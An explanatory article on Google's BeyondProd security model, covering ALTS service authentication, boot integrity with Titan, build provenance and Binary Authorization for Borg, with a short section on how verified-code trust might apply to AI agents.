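# Google's BeyondProd and trust based on verified code, and what it would mean for AI agents

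## What problem was BeyondProd built to solve?

BeyondProd is Google's security model for its production services, the programs that run live products such as Gmail, Search and Maps and handle real users' data. These programs constantly request data from each other. When someone opens an email, for example, the part of Gmail that talks to the browser requests the message from a separate storage program, which has to check whether to send it. Older corporate networks usually trusted requests that came from inside the network. BeyondProd, which Google published in December 2019, instead bases trust on facts about the program making the request, including which code it is running.

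### The network perimeter

The older arrangement is called perimeter security. A firewall, which filters traffic between a company's internal network and the internet, keeps outsiders out, and the machines inside trust one another. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare it to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can move freely inside.

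Trusting inside addresses is a weakness because an attacker who takes over one forgotten test server can send requests from an inside address. Every service that trusts inside addresses will answer them. Security engineers call this spread from machine to machine lateral movement. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) judge perimeter security insufficient because attackers' lateral movement is "unhindered" once they are through the perimeter.

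Others criticised trust based on network location before Google did. Rose and colleagues trace the criticism to a US defence project called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which publicised it in 2004. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined "zero trust" for the alternative, in which no user, device or program gets access merely for being on the right network. Google also had its own reason to take the criticism seriously. Lawfare, drawing on the findings of a US government review board, reports that a 2009 hacking campaign known as Operation Aurora compromised dozens of companies, including Google. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website outside Google's own domains, dates the company's rethinking of employee access to that attack.

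The data centre posed a further problem, which had less to do with attackers than with how Google builds software. Google's BeyondProd paper describes the traditional set-up as one large application on particular machines with fixed network addresses. In that set-up, a firewall rule for an address was in effect a rule for a program. Google instead splits its applications into microservices, small programs that each do one task and that different teams can update independently. One microservice might only store and return address-book entries. Each microservice runs in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs, so that it works the same way on any machine. The address-book container might run on ten machines in the morning and fifty in the evening, when more people are using it.

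Borg, Google's internal system for running containers, decides which machine each program runs on. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports a volume of more than 4 billion containers a week in November 2025, or about 6,600 every second. At that rate, you can learn very little about a program from its network address, since an unrelated program may have had the same machine an hour earlier.

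Microservices also communicate over the network far more than one large application does. They use remote procedure calls, which are requests from one program to another that the programmer writes much like ordinary function calls. Gmail, for example, uses one to get a user's address book from Google Contacts. Ghali and Boeuf (2017) reported in *Securing communications between Google services with Application Layer Transport Security* that the total was on the order of ten billion calls a second. An intruder inside the perimeter would have had many opportunities to join in this traffic.

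Google still protects the edge of its network with a front-end service that receives traffic from the internet and absorbs denial-of-service attacks. But it no longer assumes that a call is legitimate because it came from inside the network.

### The employee who runs a program

A stronger network perimeter does not protect against people who already work inside it. Google's paper on Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which checks that a program has passed review before it runs, defines insider risk as the potential for an employee to misuse knowledge or access, or for an outsider to do so with an employee's stolen credentials. The machines cannot distinguish between the two cases. Brewer and Venables write in *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd* that Google accepted early on that credentials would periodically fall into the wrong hands, whatever it did.

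According to a June 2024 Google document on protecting production services, such a person can reach a service in two main ways. One is administrative access, and the other is the software supply chain, the path that code takes from an engineer's keyboard to a running program. Google has separate controls for administrative access, such as temporary permissions that a colleague must approve. BeyondProd is distinctive for its controls on the software supply chain.

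An engineer on the team that runs the address-book service could copy every user's address book without breaking into the database. Her job entitles her to run programs under the service's name, so she could write a short one that sends the data to a place she controls. The database is set up to answer requests from that service, and its access rules check only the service's name, so the program would get the data without any rule failing. Someone who stole her password could do the same from another continent.

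*Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's book on secure systems, lists a similar attack, in which someone puts a modified binary (the executable file built from source code) into production and it leaks customers' credentials. The chapter treats accidents the same way, because a well-meaning engineer who builds a release from a laptop copy with unreviewed changes also gives unknown code access to user data. It concludes that a company should verify what it is deploying as well as who requested the deployment, since that person may be mistaken or malicious.

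Google's stated aim for BAB is that employees "acting alone" should not be able to reach or affect user data without authorisation and a justification. This covers one person or one stolen account, but not two engineers who conspire.

### What Google trusts instead

According to the BeyondProd paper, trust in a service should depend on its identity, the provenance of its code and the hardware it runs on. It should not depend on an IP address (a machine's number on the network) or a hostname (the machine's name on the network).

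Each of the three blocks a different attack. Services prove their identities to each other through a protocol called Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS). The intruder on the forgotten test server has an inside address but no credentials for any service that the address book accepts calls from, so the call fails. The engineer with the copying program is allowed to run jobs under the service's name, but her program has no record of review, so BAB blocks it before it gets the service's credentials. An attacker who tampers with a machine's operating system to steal the credentials Borg places there gets none, because a machine must pass an integrity check at start-up before it can host services.

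A service's name alone is only as trustworthy as the people who can run programs under it. Google described the change as a move from job identity to code identity when it announced the BAB paper in December 2019. Under job identity, trusting the address-book service means trusting everyone who can start a program as that service. Code identity instead means trusting a particular piece of reviewed code, which nobody can change without getting approval again.

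BeyondProd takes its name and much of its reasoning from BeyondCorp, the system for employees and their computers that Google introduced publicly in 2014. Ward and Beyer describe an engineer opening the company's internal code-review tool. On every request, a proxy checks that the laptop is one the company manages and keeps in good order, that the engineer belongs to the right group, and that both have a high enough trust level. It makes no difference whether the engineer is in a Google office or a coffee shop. In *BeyondProd*, Kaczorowski and Baker extend this idea to production, reasoning that if a firewall cannot fully protect a corporate network, it cannot fully protect a production network either.

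The parallel is close for identity and hardware but looser for code. A company can check an employee's identity and whether her laptop has the latest patches, but it can't inspect what she means to do. A program's instructions are written down, so at least in principle someone can read them before it runs, and BeyondProd relies heavily on this difference.

### Dates and evidence

Google began developing ALTS in 2007, according to Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017), and described it publicly in December 2017. It published the BeyondProd and BAB papers in December 2019 and last revised both in May 2024.

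Nearly all of this is Google's own description of its systems. According to a Google compliance document, outside auditors check the company against general security standards, but Google releases some of the detailed reports only under a non-disclosure agreement. Neither the BeyondProd paper nor the BAB paper cites an independent audit of the mechanism it describes. The papers are detailed and Google admits exceptions in them, which is some reason to believe them. For example, Google says that BAB covers the majority of production workloads and that some experimental ones must always run without it. Still, the papers are best read as describing a design, and readers have little means of checking how often Google's practice matches it.

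### Terms for checking software

A few terms from cryptography and hardware security recur in everything that follows, and the address-book service can illustrate most of them.

A **digest** is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the digest, and with a sound modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that have the same digest. If Google records the digest of the address-book binary when the build finishes, a machine that later receives the file can recompute the digest and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the same one Google built, but not whether it is any good.

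A **digital signature** shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer makes signatures with a private key and gives out a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. So the build system can sign the binary's digest, and any machine with the public key can confirm that the signature was made with the build system's private key. Lees and Chuvakin compare such signatures to the boarding pass a traveller shows at the airport.

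A **certificate** is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. In Google's 2017 paper, for example, an employee called Alice logs in with a password and a second factor and receives a certificate valid for 20 hours. Her software can use the certificate to show other services that it is acting for her.

**Provenance** here means a signed record of what an artifact was made from, how, and by which system. For the address-book binary, it would include the file's digest, the exact version of the source code, the build command and the identity of the build system. Spradlin and colleagues use a security incident to show why this is useful. Investigators find that a suspicious program went live on a certain day, but working out what it does from the binary alone would take too much work. With provenance, they can find the source code and read it instead.

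**Remote attestation** extends the idea from files to running machines. A chip in the machine signs a report of the software the machine has loaded, and another computer checks the report before trusting the machine. If a server started up with an altered operating system, its report would contain the wrong digests, and the checking computer could withhold the server's credentials. Google says in its infrastructure overview that only machines running the intended software and firmware can obtain credentials for the production network.

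A **trusted execution environment** is an isolated area within a processor, designed to keep the operating system, the administrator and the rest of the machine from seeing or changing what happens inside. A hospital could use one on a rented server to analyze patient records, and demand an attestation of the program before sending any records. The hospital would then rely more on the chip's maker than on the server's owner.

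### The parts of an AI agent

A shop's refund assistant could take the place of the address-book service in this example. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can send money back. It consists of a language model and several other parts around it.

The **model weights** are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns input into output. They are learned in training and stored in large files. The **system prompt** is the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before any task, for instance that refunds above 50 dollars need a manager's approval. The **harness** is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, holds the password to the payment system, and issues a refund when the model's output calls for one. The **context** is all the text the model has at a given step, such as the system prompt, the customer's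 email, the order record from the database, and perhaps notes from an earlier conversation. An **agent** is the whole system, in which the harness runs the model in a loop and gives it tools to act with.

Google's method needs something that a person can review, that a build system can trace to its source, and that does not change after it passes the checks. The address-book service's source code and configuration fit that description well. The refund assistant's harness fits it too, but the harness does not decide who gets a refund. The model's weights produce that decision from a context that includes an email written after all the checks were finished. The weights have a digest, but they contain no lines that a reviewer can read. Even for ordinary machine learning engineering, Google's BAB paper acknowledges that rapidly rewritten experimental code is poorly suited to human review before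 deployment, and that the company relies on other controls there. Before a payment service can refuse any agent that is not running reviewed code, someone has to decide which of these parts counts as the code.

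## How does one Google service prove its identity to another?

When Gmail requests someone's contacts from the address-book service, each program must first verify which service it is connected to. ALTS handles this before either program sends any user data. The programs exchange and check certificates, then agree on a secret key that protects everything they send afterwards. The services' developers write no code for this. ALTS gives the address-book service the caller's verified name, and the service accepts or refuses the request.

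Google's most detailed account of the protocol dates from December 2017. The company has since replaced some of the cryptography, but its 2024 BeyondProd paper still refers readers to the 2017 account for how the certificates work.

### The chain of certificates

The Signing Service, a central system at the top of ALTS, signs certificates with its private key. Every Google machine, in the data centres and on the corporate network, has the matching public key installed.

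The Signing Service signs **master certificates**, which go mainly to production machines and to the Borgmaster, the program that controls Borg within one cell (a group of machines). The holder of a master certificate then uses its own private key to sign the **handshake certificates** that services show each other.

Suppose Gmail presents its handshake certificate, which contains the master certificate, to the address-book service. The address-book service uses the public key in the master certificate to check the signature on the handshake certificate, then uses the Signing Service's public key to check the signature on the master certificate. It can do both checks on its own machine.

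Google uses two layers because it replaces handshake certificates much more often than master certificates. In 2017, machines received new handshake certificates every few hours but new master certificates every few months. Signing the handshake certificates locally removes most of the load from the Signing Service.

### How a service gets its certificate

The address-book service may run on fifty machines at once, and every copy needs to prove the same identity. Borg therefore issues a certificate whenever it starts a program. Google's 2017 paper describes five steps:

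1. Each Borgmaster comes with a machine master certificate and the matching private key already installed.
2. A background program called ALTSd uses that key to sign a handshake certificate for the Borgmaster, which can now make secure calls of its own.
3. The Borgmaster creates another master certificate, this time for issuing identities to services, and sends it to the Signing Service. The Signing Service signs it and records the Borgmaster as the issuer.
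4. An engineer asks Borg to run a program as the address-book service. The Borgmaster checks that she may run programs under that identity. If so, it chooses a machine, signs a handshake certificate for the address-book service, and sends the certificate and its private key to that machine over a connection protected by ALTS.
5. The program presents this certificate whenever it opens a secure connection to another service.

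The Borgmaster replaces the certificates of all running programs about every two days. As Ghali and Boeuf point out, each program has its own identity even when several share a machine, so Gmail's certificate is of no use to an unrelated program on the same machine.

This arrangement puts a great deal of trust in the Borgmaster. It can sign certificates for the services in its cell without outside approval, so an attacker who took it over could do the same. Google can limit the damage by restricting which certificates a particular Borgmaster can issue, and the paper mentions a restricted Borgmaster for a test cell.

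### The machine underneath

In the fourth step, the Borgmaster sends a private key to a machine. An attacker who had altered that machine's operating system could copy the key and impersonate the service from somewhere else. Google defends against this by stopping an altered machine from opening the connection that would deliver the key.

Google Cloud's May 2024 document on boot integrity explains how this works on machines with Titan, a security chip that Google designed. Each of these machines has a private key and certificate that identify it to other machines. Google "seals" this credential, which means that the disk stores it only in encrypted form and Titan decrypts it only if the machine started up with the software Google specified.

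For example, during a software update, Google's credential system requests from Titan an encryption key that will work only if the machine starts with the new software. The credential system checks that the key's conditions match the intended versions, then issues a new machine credential and encrypts it with that key. The encrypted credential stays on the machine's disk.

When the machine next starts, Titan measures the firmware, the first software to run, usually by computing its digest. The firmware then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel measures the programs that run on top of it. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, so an altered kernel is measured before it can run any code to conceal the change. If any measurement differs from what Google specified, the credential stays encrypted. The machine cannot authenticate to other machines,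 and Borg gives it no work until an automated repair succeeds.

The machine's ability to use its credential is evidence that it passed the start-up check. Google calls this "implicit attestation", and unlike ordinary remote attestation, it needs no signed report. According to Google's BeyondProd paper, Borg Prime (the newer name for the Borgmaster) delivers service credentials over a channel that the machine credential secures. A machine that fails the start-up check therefore can't receive the address-book service's key.

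Sealing also lets Google force machines to update. If researchers find a flaw in version A of the kernel, Google can release version B, issue credentials that only a machine running B can decrypt, and revoke the old ones. Machines still running A then drop out of the cluster. Titan's firmware has a similar safeguard. Version 5, for example, can obtain keys for version 5 and earlier but not for version 6. If version 5 has a flaw, Google can seal new credentials to version 6, and an attacker can't decrypt them by reinstalling version 5.

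These checks cover only the software that a machine loads at start-up, so an attacker can exploit a flaw in the running kernel without changing anything that Titan measured. Google also worries that someone with physical access could tap the connection between Titan and the main processor to steal the decrypted credential. In 2024 it was still developing a standard defence against this. According to the BeyondProd paper, Titan backs the start-up checks only "where supported", so not every machine gets the same protection.

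### Who may issue which identity

The certificate chain shows that the Signing Service signed a master certificate, but not that the requester had the right to use the name in it. For that, ALTS relies on a separate **ALTS policy**, which lists who may issue which categories of certificate for which identities. For example, it lets Google's internal certificate authority issue certificates to machines and employees, and lets the Borgmaster issue them to services. Every production machine has a copy of the policy.

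Google's paper illustrates the policy with Mallory, an employee who wants to reconfigure the company's network. She creates a master certificate for a powerful identity called Network Admin and sends it to the Signing Service, which signs it and records Mallory as the issuer. She then uses her master private key to sign a handshake certificate for Network Admin.

Every signature in Mallory's chain is genuine. But when she tries to connect to another service, the machine at the other end checks the policy on who may issue certificates for Network Admin. Mallory is not listed, so the handshake fails.

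The Signing Service signs Mallory's certificate because Google enforces the policy when a machine verifies a certificate, rather than when someone requests one. Google found this more flexible because different places can apply different rules. For example, a test cluster could accept certificates that a production cluster rejects. The drawback is that every machine needs a correct copy of the policy, and a machine with a faulty copy might let Mallory in.

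A service can prove its identity and still be refused a response. In Google's example, a product has a front end and a back end. Site reliability engineers, who keep Google's live services running, launch the production versions, `service-frontend-prod` and `service-backend-prod`. Developers can launch their own test versions, such as `service-frontend-dev`.

Suppose a developer's experimental front end calls the production back end. The front end has a valid certificate from the Borgmaster, so the handshake succeeds and identifies the caller as `service-frontend-dev`. The back end then refuses the request because its authorization rule accepts `service-frontend-prod` but not `service-frontend-dev`. The developer can therefore test her code without giving it access to real users' data.

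### The handshake

Certificates are not secret, so showing one proves very little. Gmail also has to prove that it holds the matching private key, without revealing the key. ALTS does this with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties compute the same secret by exchanging values that anyone may see.

In the version that ALTS uses, both sides start from the same public point G on an elliptic curve. Gmail has a private number x and a public value X = xG. The address-book service has a private number y and a public value Y = yG. Each side's public value is in its handshake certificate. Gmail computes xY and the address-book service computes yX, and both get the same result:

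xY = yX = xyG

An eavesdropper who sees only X and Y has no practical way to compute xyG with today's computers. The handshake uses this shared value in four messages:

1. **ClientInit.** Gmail sends its handshake certificate and a list of the encryption methods it supports.
2. **ServerInit.** The address-book service checks Gmail's certificate, chooses a method and computes the shared value. From that value and a transcript of the handshake, it derives three secrets called M, R and A. It sends Gmail its own certificate and its choice of method.
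3. **ServerFinished.** The address-book service uses A to compute a short code over a fixed piece of text, and sends the code to Gmail. Gmail checks the service's certificate, derives the same three secrets and confirms that the code is right.
4. **ClientFinished.** Gmail uses A to compute a code over a different fixed text and sends it back for the address-book service to check.

An impostor could copy Gmail's certificate from an earlier connection, because ALTS does not encrypt the handshake. But without x, the impostor could not compute the shared value or derive A, so his last message would contain the wrong code. Sending the address-book service's own code back to it would also fail, because the two fixed texts differ.

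ALTS then divides the data into frames and protects each one with M, so that the receiver can detect any alteration. Both sides also count the messages, so they can reject any that an attacker has repeated or reordered. In 2017, Google always encrypted traffic between sites, but often protected traffic within a site only against tampering. By April 2025, according to Google Cloud's paper on encryption in transit, ALTS encrypted all traffic by default.

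The handshake's design has some outside evidence behind it. The original PDF of Google's 2017 paper reports that Bruno Blanchet, with help from Martín Abadi, formally verified the handshake with ProVerif, a tool that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol. This is stronger support than a company's description of its own system, but it applies to the 2017 handshake, not to the software that implements it or the way Google issues certificates.

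### Reconnecting without a full handshake

The Diffie-Hellman calculation uses a lot of computing power at a company that handles billions of calls a second. ALTS reduces this computation by keeping connections open for a long time and letting services use the secret R to resume an earlier session.

At the end of a handshake, the address-book service can give Gmail a ticket containing R and Gmail's identity. It encrypts the ticket with a **resumption key**. All copies of the address-book service in the same cell share this key, so if a load balancer later sends Gmail to a different copy, that copy can decrypt the ticket, recover R and use it to derive new secrets. Neither side has to repeat the compute-intensive calculation.

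The second copy relies on another copy's check of Gmail's certificate instead of doing its own. This works only because ALTS treats all copies of a service in a cell as interchangeable. Gmail can therefore use an ALTS identity to confirm that it has reached the address-book service, but not to determine which of the fifty running copies answered.

### What a stolen key exposes

This design makes some stolen keys more damaging than they would be in other protocols. If an attacker records Gmail's encrypted traffic and later steals Gmail's private number, x, he can take Y from the recorded handshake, compute xY, derive M and decrypt the recording. Many protocols prevent this with forward secrecy, which uses a new key pair for each connection and then deletes it. The 2017 version of ALTS supports forward secrecy but leaves it off by default. Google instead replaces certificates often, so that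 a stolen key exposes only the traffic from that key's lifetime, which was about two days for a service.

A thief who steals the address-book service's private number, y, can pretend to be the address-book service. He can also pretend to be Gmail when talking to the address-book service, because he can take X from Gmail's certificate and compute yX, the same shared value that Gmail would have computed. Cryptographers call this second attack **key compromise impersonation**.

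A stolen resumption key has a similar effect. The thief can make a ticket that names any caller, and any copy of the service that shares the key will accept it. Google acknowledges that ALTS is vulnerable to key compromise impersonation by design, because it wants one copy of a service to accept tickets issued by another. A safer variant of the handshake exists, but Google considers it worth using only where services do not need to resume sessions.

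### Withdrawing a certificate

Google needs a way to make a certificate useless if someone steals its private key. Certificates usually expire, and those of Google's employees expire daily. But many certificates for production machines have no expiry date, because a machine with the wrong time might reject valid certificates and cause an outage.

For these, Google relies on a list of revoked certificates. Each certificate has a 64-bit revocation ID, with 8 bits for its category and 56 bits to identify it. A central service compiles the list into a file of a few megabytes and sends it to the machines that use ALTS. During a handshake, each side looks up the other's certificate in its local copy. The lookup is fast and needs no call to a central server, but a machine will keep accepting a stolen certificate until the updated list arrives.

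The original 2017 PDF says the revocation system was still in deployment testing. It was probably in regular use by May 2024, because the BeyondProd paper lists an "unrevoked" certificate among the conditions for access to user data.

### Comparison with mutual TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. Usually only the website presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do, which makes it similar in concept to ALTS. The main difference is that a website's certificate names a particular web address, while an ALTS certificate names a service that may run on any machine. ALTS is also simpler, because Google controls both ends of every connection and does not have to support old software. When Google began work on ALTS in 2007, TLS came bundled with older protocols that did not meet Google's security standards. TLS has since improved, and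 its current version, 1.3, normally provides forward secrecy. Google now offers mutual TLS to its cloud customers, so another company could identify its services by certificate without building its own protocol.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out x from X, which would break the Diffie-Hellman exchange. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but an attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it years later. Kölbl, Misoczki and Schmieg (2022), in *Securing tomorrow today*, announced that Google had added a second key exchange to ALTS, based on NTRU-HRSS, a method that experts expect to withstand quantum computers. Google also kept the elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker has to break both. This caution was reasonable because researchers had broken several of the newer methods without a quantum computer.

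*Post-Quantum Cryptography at Google* (Schmieg, 2023) describes a change to the handshake: Gmail's first message now includes an additional public key. The address-book service uses this key to encrypt a secret that only Gmail can recover, and sends the encrypted secret in its reply. The old certificates and key pairs stay in place.

The change should also reduce the damage from a stolen certificate key. The thief would need Gmail's additional private key to decrypt recorded traffic, and Gmail may have deleted that key by then. But Schmieg calls these keys only "somewhat ephemeral", which suggests that services reuse them for a while.

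By April 2025, the supported methods included ML-KEM, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has standardized. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* reports that Google completed this part of the change to ALTS in 2025.

Kölbl and colleagues did not make the signatures on certificates quantum-resistant in 2022, reasoning that an attacker who learns to forge signatures in the future cannot use them to decrypt past connections. Help Net Security's *Google races to secure encryption before quantum threats arrive* (2026) quotes two Google security leaders as saying that the company now gives priority to protecting authentication. Google's August 2026 roadmap gives 2026 or 2027 as the date for quantum-resistant authentication in ALTS, according to Ivezic's summary in *Google Cloud Put Dates on Its PQC Migration*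 (2026). Until then, an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could forge the Signing Service's signature and create a certificate for any service.

### Which code holds the certificate?

Even if every signature is genuine and every key is safe, ALTS shows only which service is calling. In the 2017 procedure, the Borgmaster checks whether an engineer may run programs as the address-book service, but not what her program does. The certificate it issues contains the service's identity and the values needed for the handshake. Google's description does not mention a digest of the program.

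The engineer's address-book copying program would therefore pass all of these checks. The Borgmaster would give it a genuine certificate, and its handshake with the database would succeed. To stop her, Google has to check the program itself before Borg issues the certificate, and it uses Binary Authorization for Borg to do this.

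## How does Google check that a service runs reviewed code?

BAB checks a program when someone asks Borg to start it. Each service has rules about the code and settings that may run under its name, and Borg gives a program the service's certificate only if BAB finds that the program meets them. By default, Google's build system must have built the program from code in Google's repository, where a second engineer normally reviews every change.

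To stop the engineer with the copying program, BAB relies on signed records of where the program came from. It does not try to work out from the binary what the program will do.

Google Cloud's paper on BAB describes four steps between an engineer's change and a running service: code review, a verifiable build, containerized deployment and a service identity. Suppose Ben, another engineer on the team, wants the address book to store birthdays.

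### From a change to a running service

Ben first sends his change to a colleague for **code review**. Most of Google's source code is in one central repository, so Google can enforce review in one place. The repository accepts a change only after at least one engineer other than the author has approved it. The owners of the affected system must also agree.

Spradlin and colleagues describe code review as a form of multi-party authorization, in which nobody can make a change alone. Some companies require two signatures on a large cheque for the same reason. Someone who steals an engineer's password can propose a malicious change but can't approve it. The protection still depends on the reviewer understanding the change, or asking about it, before approving it.

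Code from outside Google gets less scrutiny. If Ben's change uses an open-source library for handling dates, Google checks that the imported version is appropriate, for example that it is the latest one. But Google often doesn't review each change the library's developers made as it would review a change to its own code.

After Ben submits the change, Google's build system turns the source code into a binary, a step called the **verifiable build**. The system runs in an environment isolated from the employees who request builds, and it signs a provenance record for each binary.

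For **containerized deployment**, Google packages the binary into a container image and submits it to Borg as a job. The job's configuration specifies the image to run and its settings, such as a database address. Google treats containers as immutable, so engineers are not supposed to patch a program while it runs. To fix a mistake in the birthday feature, Ben has to change the source code again, and the new version goes through the same steps.

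Finally, the job needs a **service identity**. Only the employees responsible for the address-book service can start jobs under its name, and Borg then issues the job's ALTS certificate.

### What provenance contains

Spradlin and colleagues recommend the following fields for a provenance record. The examples show what each might contain for Ben's new version of the address book.

| Field | Contents | Example |
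|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Proof of which system made the record, usually a signature over the other fields | The build system's signature |
| Outputs | The digest of each file that the build produced | The digest of the address-book binary |
| Sources | The main input, with its location and exact version | The address-book code, at the version that includes birthdays |
| Dependencies | Everything else that the build needed | The date library and the compiler |
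| Command | The command that started the build | "Build the address-book server" |
| Environment | Other details that someone would need to repeat the build | The type of processor |

Only authenticity and outputs are strictly required in a record, because it needs a signature to prevent forgery and a digest to identify the file it describes.

The other fields are useful because each input they record can change the finished program. GCC, a widely used compiler, has an option called `-D` that lets the person who starts a build redefine names in the source code, so someone could build fully reviewed code and get a program that behaves quite differently. If the build system lets people choose such options, a later check has to inspect the ones they chose. Debian, a free operating system, always uses the same build command, so its records leave the command out.

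### Keeping engineers away from the signing key

A build is **verifiable** if other people have good reason to trust its provenance. This is hard to achieve because a build system has to run commands that engineers write. For example, the address-book team might have a script that generates part of the program during the build. Spradlin and colleagues point out that this effectively lets users run any code they like on the build system.

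If the script ran alongside the key that signs provenance, the copying engineer could write a script that steals the key and use it to sign a false record that her program came from reviewed code. A malicious script could also put false information into the record, interfere with another build on the same system, or leave behind something that corrupts later builds.

Spradlin and colleagues recommend splitting the work in two. A trusted program called the orchestrator prepares a clean environment, starts the build and signs the provenance when the build finishes. The engineers' commands run in a separate environment, such as a sandbox or another machine, that has no access to the signing key.

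The orchestrator can also control what goes into the build. If Ben's build script downloaded the date library over an unprotected connection, an attacker could substitute another version. In a **hermetic build**, engineers declare all the inputs in advance, including the compiler, and only the orchestrator fetches them. An engineer who wanted to use a compiler with a hidden back door would have to name it in the source code, where a reviewer could see it.

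A verifier can also check provenance by fetching the same source code, running the same build command and checking that the result is identical bit for bit. This removes the need to trust the original builder, but many builds produce slightly different files each time. A build can also take minutes or hours, while a deployment decision often has to take milliseconds. Debian addresses this delay by having independent "rebuilders" repeat the builds in advance and store their results for others to look up.

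Google instead trusts a single build service, so it needs to build each program only once. As a result, an attacker who took control of that service could sign false provenance for any program at Google.

### The rules for each service

The owners of every service on Borg must write a **service-specific policy**, which defines the code and configuration that may run under the service's identity. By default, it contains three rules:

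- **Code must be auditable.** Provenance from a verifiable build must link the container image to source code that people can read. Google keeps that source code for at least 18 months, even if the engineer never submitted it to the main repository.
- **Code must be submitted.** The build system must have used code from a specified place in the repository. Submitted code has generally been through review.
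- **Configuration must be submitted.** The job's settings must go through the same review and submission as its code.

The copying engineer could break any of these rules. If she builds her program on her laptop, it has no provenance, so it is not auditable. If she gives Google's build system an unreviewed draft, the program has genuine provenance and is auditable, but she has not submitted the code. If she takes the real address-book binary and changes a setting so that it sends its backups to her own server, she meets both rules about code but breaks the rule about configuration.

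The configuration rule also guards against mistakes by well-meaning engineers. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never build a production program from a modified local copy might readily deploy an unreviewed configuration change. One wrong setting could connect a live front end to a test version of its back end.

The engineer can't just delete the rule that blocks her, because changing a policy is a code change that someone else must review. She also can't get around the rule by running the program under another name, because the database would not recognise that name as the address-book service.

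BAB applies the policy at deployment because it may not be clear at build time where the program will run or which data it will read. The same binary could run under a test identity with loose rules and under a production identity with strict ones.

Spradlin and colleagues suggest further rules that a company could add, such as requiring that the program has passed its tests or that a recent scan found no known vulnerabilities. A rule about recent scans would catch an engineer who redeploys last year's address-book binary, which passed review but has a flaw that researchers have since discovered. They also recommend applying only one policy to each deployment, because with two, engineers would have to know whether a program must pass both or only one.

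### A policy check in three tests

The chapter by Spradlin and colleagues describes in detail a policy for MySQL, a widely used database program. The policy allows a container image only if the build system made it from the GitHub repository `mysql/mysql-server`. When the build system makes an image, it produces a provenance record with the image's digest and the source repository's address, and signs the record with its private key.

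Before the image runs, a policy engine makes three tests:

1. It uses the build system's public key to check the signature on the provenance.
2. It computes the image's digest and compares it with the digest in the provenance.
3. It checks that the source repository in the provenance is exactly `mysql/mysql-server`.

Suppose an attacker has made a version of MySQL that sends him a copy of every customer record. He could build the image on his own computer and write a provenance record that gives the image's correct digest and names the official repository as its source. But he does not have the build system's private key, so the record would fail the signature test. A genuine record that he edited would also fail, because the signature would no longer match the contents.

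He could instead attach the official image's provenance, unaltered, to his own image. The signature would be valid, but his image would fail the digest test because its digest differs from the one in the record.

He might also copy the repository to his own GitHub account, add his code there and get the real build system to build it. The signature is then valid and the digest matches, but the build system has recorded his repository as the source, so the image fails the repository test.

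A company that checked only for the build system's signature would have accepted that last image. The company could try to prevent this with a different signing key for each repository, but the build system would then have to choose the right key every time, which would be hard to confirm. With provenance, the build system needs only one key, and each service's policy lists its accepted repository.

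The attacker could still pass all three tests by getting his change into `mysql/mysql-server` itself. Only the people who review changes to that repository could stop him there.

### Why Borg makes the check

A policy check is useful only if nobody can bypass it. If Google ran BAB in the tool that engineers use to release software, the copying engineer could skip the tool and send her request straight to Borg. Spradlin and colleagues therefore recommend placing the check at a **choke point** that every deployment request must pass through.

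Borg Prime, formerly called the Borgmaster, is such a point because it both starts jobs and issues their ALTS certificates. When it receives a new job, it checks with BAB before granting the certificate. If the job does not meet the service's policy, Borg does not start it, even if the person requesting it has permission to run jobs under that identity.

The copying engineer's program therefore never gets the certificate it needs to call the database. The 2017 account of ALTS omits this check when describing how Borg issues certificates, but BAB already existed then. Google (2021) wrote that it had used BAB for more than eight years.

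The database also doesn't have to do the check itself. It can accept a valid certificate for the address-book service because Borg Prime refuses any program that does not meet the service's policy. However, a fault in BAB or Borg Prime could affect every service that relies on them. Google says it tightly controls the systems that enforce BAB, with strict automated requirements and additional manual controls.

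### Checking jobs that are already running

A job that met its policy when it started may not meet it later. For example, the address book's owners might tighten their policy on Monday to require a recent vulnerability scan, while copies of the program from the previous week are still running.

BAB therefore checks jobs again at least once a day for as long as they run. If a job does not meet the current policy, BAB notifies the service's owners. According to Google's description, the check at deployment blocks jobs that fail, while this later check raises alerts, so a job that fails the later check may keep running until someone acts.

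These later checks need good records of what people deployed. Spradlin and colleagues report that a request to start a Borg job did not contain enough information by itself, because it referred to software packages and reserved machine resources described elsewhere. Google had to combine three sets of logs to reconstruct each full request.

### Overriding the check in an emergency

Google lets engineers override BAB with an emergency response flag when waiting for a review would do more harm than skipping it. Security engineers often call this kind of mechanism **breakglass**. If a back end is failing, for example, an engineer may need to redirect users to a healthy one sooner than the normal release process might allow. The flag also lets engineers deploy software if BAB itself breaks down.

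An engineer who uses the flag must give a justification. BAB logs the job's details, including the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. It then notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

The copying engineer could also use the flag by inventing an outage, then start her program and take the address book before anyone read the notification. But the security team would have her name, her excuse and a copy of her code, so BAB would detect the theft without preventing it. Spradlin and colleagues stress that overrides should be rare, since investigators would struggle to find one malicious override among hundreds of legitimate ones.

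### What went wrong in practice

Google's first system for storing provenance had a problem with empty files. The build system uploaded each provenance record to a database, and the policy engine looked up the record by the file's digest when someone deployed the file. Identical files have identical digests, and many builds output an empty file, so the database accumulated millions of provenance records for the empty file's digest.

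To approve an empty file, the policy engine had to search those records for one that met the policy. If it found none, it could not give the engineer a useful explanation. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of an engineer who needed to know which source repository was wrong but was told only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. The search time also grew in proportion to the number of records, and these checks took several orders of magnitude longer than Google's target of 100 milliseconds.

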